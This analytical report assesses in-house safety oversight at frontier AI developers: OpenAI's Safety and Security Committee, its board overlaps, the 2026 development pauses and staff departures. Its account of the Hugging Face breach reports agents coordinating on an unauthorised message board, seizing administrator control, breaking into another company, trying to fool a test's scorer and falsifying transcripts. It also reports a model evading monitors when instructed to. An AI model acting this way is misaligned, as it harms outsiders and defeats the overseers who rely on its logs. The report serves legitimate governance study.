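These safeguards have gaps, however. OpenAI had to give the contract containing the approval right to California's attorney general but did not have to publish it, so outsiders don't know how the company defines an action "relating to safety and security". The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, but a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The committee also oversees model development, and its approval right may cover decisions about training, but confirming that would require seeing the contract. The duty to the mission is also less strict than it sounds, because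 directors who can't consider profits could still argue that a delay would hurt humanity by letting a less careful competitor take the lead.

### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. He said more when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued because he believed the for-profit business was overshadowing the nonprofit's mission.

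Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of Kolter's testimony, in which he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He testified that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it met no pushback when it used its authority.

This is firmer evidence than anything public about the influence of Anthropic's Trust, because a named person testified in court about specific actions. Delays caused by the committee's questions may matter as much as formal ones. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, had a similar committee, and its chair asked how the testers had chosen their 300 attempts to get past the filters. If the safety group needed a week to answer, the release would slip by a week without a veto, and the answer might lead to better tests.

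Kolter's testimony is limited evidence because he was describing his own committee, in a case where evidence of effective nonprofit oversight helped OpenAI. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was not ruling on how well the committee works. Outsiders still don't know when the two formal delays took place or why the committee asked for them. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Kolter called the delays requests, so it isn't clear that the committee has ever had to overrule anyone.

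OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after finding that it had Critical hacking ability. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch reporting. If so, the committee must have cleared Astra, but OpenAI didn't mention the committee in its accounts of the decision. Two days before the release, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm under its Preparedness Framework. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, OpenAI summarised the tests and safeguards without saying who approved them. Two years earlier, it had disclosed the committee's review of o1.

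The committee's reasoning on Astra would be worth knowing because the evidence was mixed. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. An independent assessor would have to judge whether the better behaviour made up for the weaker monitoring, and how closely the tests resembled real use.

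No authority had to approve Astra's release either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the US government's review before release was voluntary and did not amount to clearance, and that Europe has no such check. Apart from the two boards, the SSC was probably the only body outside management that could have stopped Astra before release.

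Later that month, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 amid security worries, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). Management, the SAG or the committee could have asked for the delay, so unless OpenAI discloses who did, it isn't evidence that the committee works.

### Briefings from management and no known staff

An IEC 61508 assessor can question everyone who worked on a system, but the SSC relies heavily on briefings from company leadership. Managers who want a release to go ahead can influence the committee's view without lying, by choosing which results to present and how much time to spend on each.

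Kolter's right to information has a similar weakness. He receives what OpenAI's directors receive, so a problem nobody reports to them won't reach him that way. The committee has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, and Kolter's testimony shows that it asks for more data. But its members can ask only about problems they have some reason to suspect. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the failures of OpenAI's test environments before the Hugging Face breach.

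The committee's members serve part-time. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of Kolter's testimony, and they work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff helps it oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but, as of September 2026, still had no chief executive.

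Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant that it has no role in oversight. The description is still odd, because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board.

The nonprofit could ask for more. Under the California agreement, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and services the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Even a team of four or five could repeat a sample of the tests and talk to engineers without their managers present. It would be better for the nonprofit to hire the team itself, because employees on loan from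 the company would go back to the managers they had been checking.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. The September 2026 review, which Encode helped write, found no sign that the committee had hired staff.

Employees who speak up are another source of evidence. In autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee may hear less about whatever the briefings leave out.

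### Two boards, mostly the same people

When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman sat on both boards, as did David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined them in July. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website.

The overlap between the two boards weakens the nonprofit's main power over the company, which is to remove the company's directors. If the company's board neglected safety, most of the nonprofit's directors would have to vote on whether to remove themselves from it.

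Overlapping membership also affects the SSC, since D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on the company's board as well. Suppose that the board approves a budget in January that assumes a new model will be on sale by June. In May, test results suggest that the model needs another three months of work. The rule requires the committee's members to ignore the lost revenue, but three of the four approved the budget and know what the delay will cost, which could still influence their decision.

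The agreement's remedy is annual training, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, to remind directors who sit on both boards that their duties are to the mission. Training can clarify a director's legal duties but is less likely to change how the director sees colleagues or a plan they made together. But directors who sit on both boards also know more about the company's plans, which could help them ask better questions.

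The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony has since provided some evidence of this, though not of a case in which the company resisted.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is therefore the second director with a seat on the nonprofit board alone.

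OpenAI clearly meets Delaware's condition, which calls for two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who don't sit on the company's board. California's wording differs slightly, referring to a "current" nonprofit director. On a strict reading, someone already on the nonprofit board in October 2025 would have had to give up a seat on the company's board. The parties probably didn't mean that, and Not For Private Gain doesn't read the condition that way.

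Christiano makes the committee much better at judging evidence. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop training models on human feedback. He and Kolter can both question technical results in detail, whereas Anthropic's Trust no longer has an alignment researcher. OpenAI directors still hold three of the committee's five seats.

Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. Critics say AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). In his government role, Christiano will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his expertise in evaluating models.

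Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, describes joining as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and wants outsiders to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stresses that these are subjective estimates.

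Christiano was gloomier in a November lecture, giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, finds it hard to reconcile such warnings with a seat on the board. Christiano answers that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. His willingness to say this while serving suggests some independence of mind. But the committee's proceedings are confidential, so the public may never learn whether he opposed a release.

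### The critics' review and OpenAI's position

The September 2026 review on the Not For Private Gain website is the work of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode. It checks OpenAI against 20 commitments in the agreements with the attorneys general:

| Verdict | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit keeps its power over the company's directors; the committee can halt releases |
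| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee has its approval right; its chair can observe company board meetings |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Audit, pay and nominating committees made up of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; giving the nonprofit enough resources; a majority of independent directors |
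| To be determined | 2 | The second separate director; the first annual report |

Christiano's appointment appears to settle the question of the second director. For eight commitments, the reviewers could only presume that OpenAI was complying. The contract on the approval right, the agreement on staff and services, and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority are unpublished. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the committee exists and has acted, but not exactly what it is entitled to do.

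The reviewers are not neutral. They regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, and OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. Their verdict that OpenAI is potentially noncompliant with the duty to consider only the mission also seems a little harsh, because it rests mainly on incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Such incidents show that someone made bad decisions, but directors can make bad decisions without thinking about profit. The criticism about staff is stronger, because OpenAI could easily refute it by publishing a number.

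OpenAI says the structure works and that the attorneys general helped to strengthen it. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI" and argued that governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. OpenAI has given the committee oversight of the investigation into the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters, a news organisation whose article KPBS published, asked for details of the safeguards for the nonprofit's independence.

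OpenAI's annual report on progress toward its mission could answer some of these questions. The company must publish one at least once a year, so the first is due around the end of October 2026. It had not been published when the review appeared in September. The agreement doesn't require the report to cover the SSC, but the reviewers want it to cover when and how the committee used its authority, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and how much money and staff it has. They also want OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing, which the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

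### The committee and the separation tests

| Test | How the SSC does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Management line | Mixed | It belongs to the nonprofit and has no employees as members, but three of its five members are also company directors |
| Resources | Strong on paper, weak in practice | The nonprofit can demand staff and services, but the committee has no known staff |
| Release authority | Mixed | It can halt a release against management's wishes, but most of its members also help to run the company that releases the model |
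| Protection from removal | Mixed | Altman can't dismiss members alone, but he sits on the board to which the committee belongs |
| Access and competence | Competence strong, access mixed | Two members are AI researchers, but management supplies most of the evidence |
| Criteria | Mixed | The company writes the framework, but the committee can ask for more than it requires |

The SSC does better on these tests than the Responsible Scaling Officer or the SAG, and it is the only one of the four bodies that gets even partial credit on criteria. It can't set rules for the company in advance, but it doesn't have to accept a release just because the framework allows it. Nobody outside OpenAI had a say in the framework or the committee's standards, so two committees with the same powers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

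OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't require a warning before a member is replaced. Its only limit on replacing members is that the chair must stay off the company's board. The nonprofit's board could presumably replace Christiano on the committee with a more accommodating director without changing the committee's authority.

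Kolter and Christiano individually come close to I3 independence under ISO 26262, since neither reports to the company's management or has a vote on its board. The committee as a whole doesn't reach I3, because it depends on the company for its evidence and most of its members share responsibility for the company. IEC's note on in-house assessors would be even harder to satisfy, because it calls for an organisation and the committee is a part-time body with two experts.

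OpenAI could fix much of this without any change to the law or its corporate structure. The nonprofit could use its right to resources to hire a small permanent staff, and the committee could commission its own tests from outside assessors, including the four organisations that began working inside the company in November under OpenAI's pilot. These tests would make the committee more independent only if the assessors reported to it directly, without management editing their findings first.

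## What have in-house checks stopped, and what have they missed?

The best public evidence on how in-house checks perform dates from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their own development and admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

OpenAI's pauses began after the Hugging Face breach, which it disclosed on 21 July. It first stopped research use of its frontier models wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. After its early August finding on Astra, it paused all work on that model that didn't meet its new security controls. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, while smaller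 runs and product work continued. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

No public evidence suggests that an in-house body forced these steps. OpenAI's announcements don't mention a request from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

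A written rule probably did affect how the company handled Astra. Once the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, carrying on as before would have broken its promise in the Preparedness Framework. The SAG presumably helped reach that conclusion. But because the framework had no safeguards for Critical models, management decided which work to stop and under what conditions it could restart.

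OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not given a total. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Forlini cites experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to Astra was fairly short, since OpenAI released it less than four weeks after the August finding.

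### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, Anthropic had announced a temporary slowdown of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the slowdown but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

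Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

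The delay looks like the chief executive's choice. The Responsible Scaling Officer or the Long-Term Benefit Trust may well have argued for it, but no rule clearly obliged the company to accept their advice. Anthropic deserves credit for holding back without waiting for its competitors, nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause, but its leaders could choose differently next time.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other developers keep going. The estimate doesn't include the cost to Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public and would have to explain any lost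 revenue to its new shareholders. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix a security problem that would have mattered in January.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's checks repeatedly detected signs of trouble but did not stop it. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. Since May, agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had been leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other and mostly from the internet.

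OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and to the hacking test behind it | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
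| 5 July | After agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, cut off the agents' access and made fixes |
| 7 July | No new finding | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | No alert that led to action | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
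| 19–20 July | A new alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and told the company |

Hugging Face discovered the breach. It had shut the agents out by 13 July and reported the attack to the police before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, a week after the worst of the damage. The alert led OpenAI to discover its models' role within a day, and without it the two companies might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same attack.

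On 27 June, the on-call staff made an understandable mistake. A test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert during one is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The more worrying sign was that agents working on separate tasks were cooperating. A security team would ask whether anyone had broken in, while an alignment researcher would probably have asked why the agents were talking to each other. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams.

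Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in late May, and responders saw it again in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered on 5 and 6 July. They fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator control, then let the tests resume. They might have decided differently if they had known agents had been cooperating for eight weeks.

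OpenAI's decision to restart on 7 July was probably the most important one in the incident. Two days earlier, staff had learned that agents under test had taken over part of the company's infrastructure. In a plant that follows IEC 61508, the fixes would count as a modification and call for a new analysis before the restart. OpenAI has not said who approved its restart or what evidence they saw.

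### Who could have stopped the tests?

It isn't clear that anyone had the job of deciding. OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident includes clarifying "decision rights", or who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, so these rights were probably unclear in June. The company is also building tools that let responders find and halt tests across the whole company, which suggests they had no quick and reliable way to do so.

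OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that OpenAI's staff shut the models down only after the models had broken into another company.

The SSC and the SAG had little opportunity to intervene. The SSC's clearest power is over releases, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. In its account, OpenAI describes no role for the SAG in the decisions of June and early July, and it mentions both bodies only as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs.

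OpenAI has not disclosed what, if anything, it told the SSC before the breach. The committee almost certainly didn't hear about the message board from the leaders in charge of incident response, because those leaders didn't know about it.

OpenAI has since introduced rules under which monitors should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, if the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Staff now need a reason to continue after such an alert, rather than a reason to stop as in June, which is closer to how the writer of a safety case has to think. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company tested the claim itself, on an incident it had already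 studied in detail.

### What did the two investigations establish?

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the same day as a 91-page study by outsiders, according to Fortune (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

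OpenAI's document covers April to late July, including what its staff noticed, how it responded and what it plans to change. Wijk and colleagues focus on what the agents did and why, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

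On some points the outsiders' findings sit uneasily with OpenAI's account:

- **Motive.** OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours. They think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could fool the scorer.
- **Concealment.** OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI may be using "logs" in a narrower sense, but neither document explains the difference.
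- **Rarity.** OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. Several of its researchers told the outsiders that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

The disagreement about motive matters because the motive affects the remedy. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they were trying to deceive whatever was judging them, the problem could appear in any test, including those the SAG relies on to decide whether a model is safe.

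In its document, OpenAI also admits that its training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using forbidden tools, and that this behaviour increased during one training run. METR and Redwood couldn't have reported this, because finding it required access to the training records and training was outside the scope of their investigation.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, who had proposed most of them earlier. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. On the first visit, which lasted two days, the investigators worked with transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set. In total, they spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts.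 They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

The terms were in some respects better than an ordinary consultancy's. METR took no payment, although OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the study except the description of its scope and terms, so readers can at least see what the investigators weren't allowed to examine. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

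Wijk and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their report. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught several errors in the agents' analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and admit that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

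Together, the two documents establish fairly well what the agents did, but they contain much less about the people who were supposed to be in control. The outsiders didn't examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. So far, only OpenAI itself is investigating these questions about its conduct. It says it is still reviewing its procedures for such incidents and that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

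### Anthropic's incidents and an older case at Microsoft

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). PBS reports similar events at Meta. Not For Private Gain says Anthropic and Meta made a simpler mistake than OpenAI did, by accidentally leaving models in a test environment that wasn't sealed off, and considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three.

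Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the breaches, but the timing suggests that it found them by reviewing old tests after OpenAI's failure made headlines. If so, its usual checks missed the breaches when they happened. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, regular internal reviews and a Trust with a broad right to information, but none of these was designed to detect an open connection in a test environment. The breaches at Anthropic also weaken the idea that OpenAI's failure came from something peculiar to OpenAI.

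OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful new models before the companies released them. In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The source, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that they had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said that the board approved them afterwards.

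Releases were supposed to need the joint board's approval, a power the SAG lacks, but the board could not use it on a test it didn't know about. OpenAI's message board and Microsoft's trial in India are very different cases, but in both, the people best placed to object found out late, if at all. A right to approve releases is therefore worth little unless someone must also report every test and release to the body that approves them.

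### Why the record is skewed both ways

Outsiders see only a small and unrepresentative sample of what in-house bodies do. When a safety group persuades a product team to spend another month on a model's filters, the company has no reason to announce it, and doing so could reveal a weakness to attackers, embarrass the team and alarm investors. The public knows about the two delays that the SSC formally requested only because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit.

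Companies tend to publish the successes that make their leaders look careful. OpenAI presented its two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", and Anthropic announced its limits on the release of Claude Mythos Preview. A safety officer overruling a reluctant chief executive would be much better evidence of independence, but companies are least likely to publicise such a case. The lack of any confirmed example is therefore weak evidence that this never happens.

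Many failures also stay hidden. OpenAI's staff had known about the message board for weeks, but the public learned of it only because the agents attacked another company and that company said so publicly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report the missed warnings only after OpenAI had published them. If the agents had damaged nothing outside OpenAI, the warnings of May and June might have stayed internal.

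There is some evidence of other cases. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the breach asking whether it knew of similar incidents. According to Ryan, it refused to answer. In September, news emerged that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported this incident but, according to Fortune (2026), would not say when. The date matters because the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe ones.

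The public record can make a safety group that catches most problems look the same as one that catches none. In an invented example, two rival companies, Larkfield and Corran, each plan five dangerous steps in a year. Larkfield's safety group stops four and misses one, which harms an outside company. Corran's safety group misses all five, but only one harms an outsider. Both companies end the year with one public failure and no public successes.

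No one can calculate how often in-house checks work at frontier developers, or rank the developers by counting their incidents. A company that looks harder for problems and admits more of them may seem worse than one that does neither. Detailed accounts of single failures are more useful, because they show where a warning stopped being passed on and who had the power to act on it.

Reporting laws will fill part of the gap in the public record, but they cover incidents, not the occasions when a check worked. Developers could fill the rest with little effort. For example, OpenAI could publish how many times a year its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee recommended a delay, how often management agreed and how long the delays lasted, without naming a model or describing a weakness.

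## What do staff departures show?

Most staff departures are weak evidence that in-house oversight is failing, because people also leave for better pay or more interesting work. Critics often read more into resignations because outsiders usually hear when the head of a frontier developer's safety group resigns, but rarely hear when the group wins an internal argument. What the company does with the post afterwards and what the person who left is free to say are usually more informative than the departure itself.

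### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The most serious case involved overseers rather than staff. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023). Staff threatened to leave en masse, and by 21 November the company had decided to rehire him. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat (Fortune, 2024). Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left the board.

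The best documentary evidence on Altman's dismissal is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers but in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

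Toner and McCauley agreed that trust was the issue, but they thought it had a lot to do with safety. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had several times misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman would tell one person the opposite of what he had told another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Under cross-examination, Altman denied that he had fostered a toxic culture of lying (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

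These accounts are compatible. The directors could have concluded that they could no longer oversee the person in charge of the models even if they didn't believe any particular model was dangerous. An assessor who can't rely on the evidence has a reason to stop work, even if they haven't found a fault.

The crisis is also the clearest evidence on protection from removal. The directors were formally very secure because no shareholder could vote them out, but the company couldn't function without its staff, who wanted Altman back. The directors also made mistakes that would have weakened any board, such as giving no notice to the people whose support they needed. Still, future overseers at OpenAI know that most of the directors who used the board's strongest power lost their seats within days. Toner and McCauley wrote in their reply to the WilmerHale review that "resistance to thorough oversight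 should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved some of its members to other teams, where they could continue similar work.

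In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, estimates that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained by August. He describes people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and a chilling effect on people who wanted to publish research on the risks. But he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. OpenAI said that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

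John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder on Kokotajlo's list, illustrates the difficulty. When he moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to focus more deeply on alignment and return to hands-on technical work (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that he was confident OpenAI would thrive without him. Leike went to Anthropic too. Either man could have thought that OpenAI neglected safety, or simply that Anthropic was a better place to do the research he liked, and a polite farewell message is consistent with both.

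Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, also left that October. The team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, and OpenAI closed it. Brundage said he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. In later work on outside audits, he argued against letting AI companies check themselves. Rosie Campbell, who was on the team, testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered team members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. She thought it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work.

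Campbell's testimony is more useful than most farewell messages because she gave it under oath and explained what the company had stopped doing. She objected to the loss of a team that might have produced findings, but did not describe a suppressed finding. Under cross-examination she accepted that developing commercial AI products takes a great deal of computing power, which is roughly OpenAI's case for becoming more commercial, but she said the mission did not necessarily need that computing power.

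### Could the people who left speak freely?

A former employee's silence means little if speaking would have cost them a lot of money. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth.

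Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except in agreements that bound both sides. Vox later published company documents, signed by executives, that contained the power to cancel equity, and critics doubted that the leadership had been unaware of it.

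Before May 2024, outsiders could reasonably have taken the absence of complaints from departing staff as mildly reassuring. Once the departure terms became public, outsiders could infer almost nothing from that silence, because staff had the same financial reason to say nothing whether or not they had serious concerns. Exits since then are somewhat easier to interpret, although former staff still have confidentiality duties, often own shares in the company, and may want to work with its leaders again.

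### Exits in 2025 and 2026

The people in OpenAI's safety posts kept changing. In April 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of preparedness, announced that he had become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to get back to building things. In *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a spokesperson says that Candela had been closely involved in writing the new Preparedness Framework, and that OpenAI had moved all governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which Sandhini Agarwal chaired. Agarwal left the company in July 2026.

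In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness. He held the post for about five months, and by August had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI also transferred the seven members of its Mission Alignment team to other teams in February and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam resigned in July.

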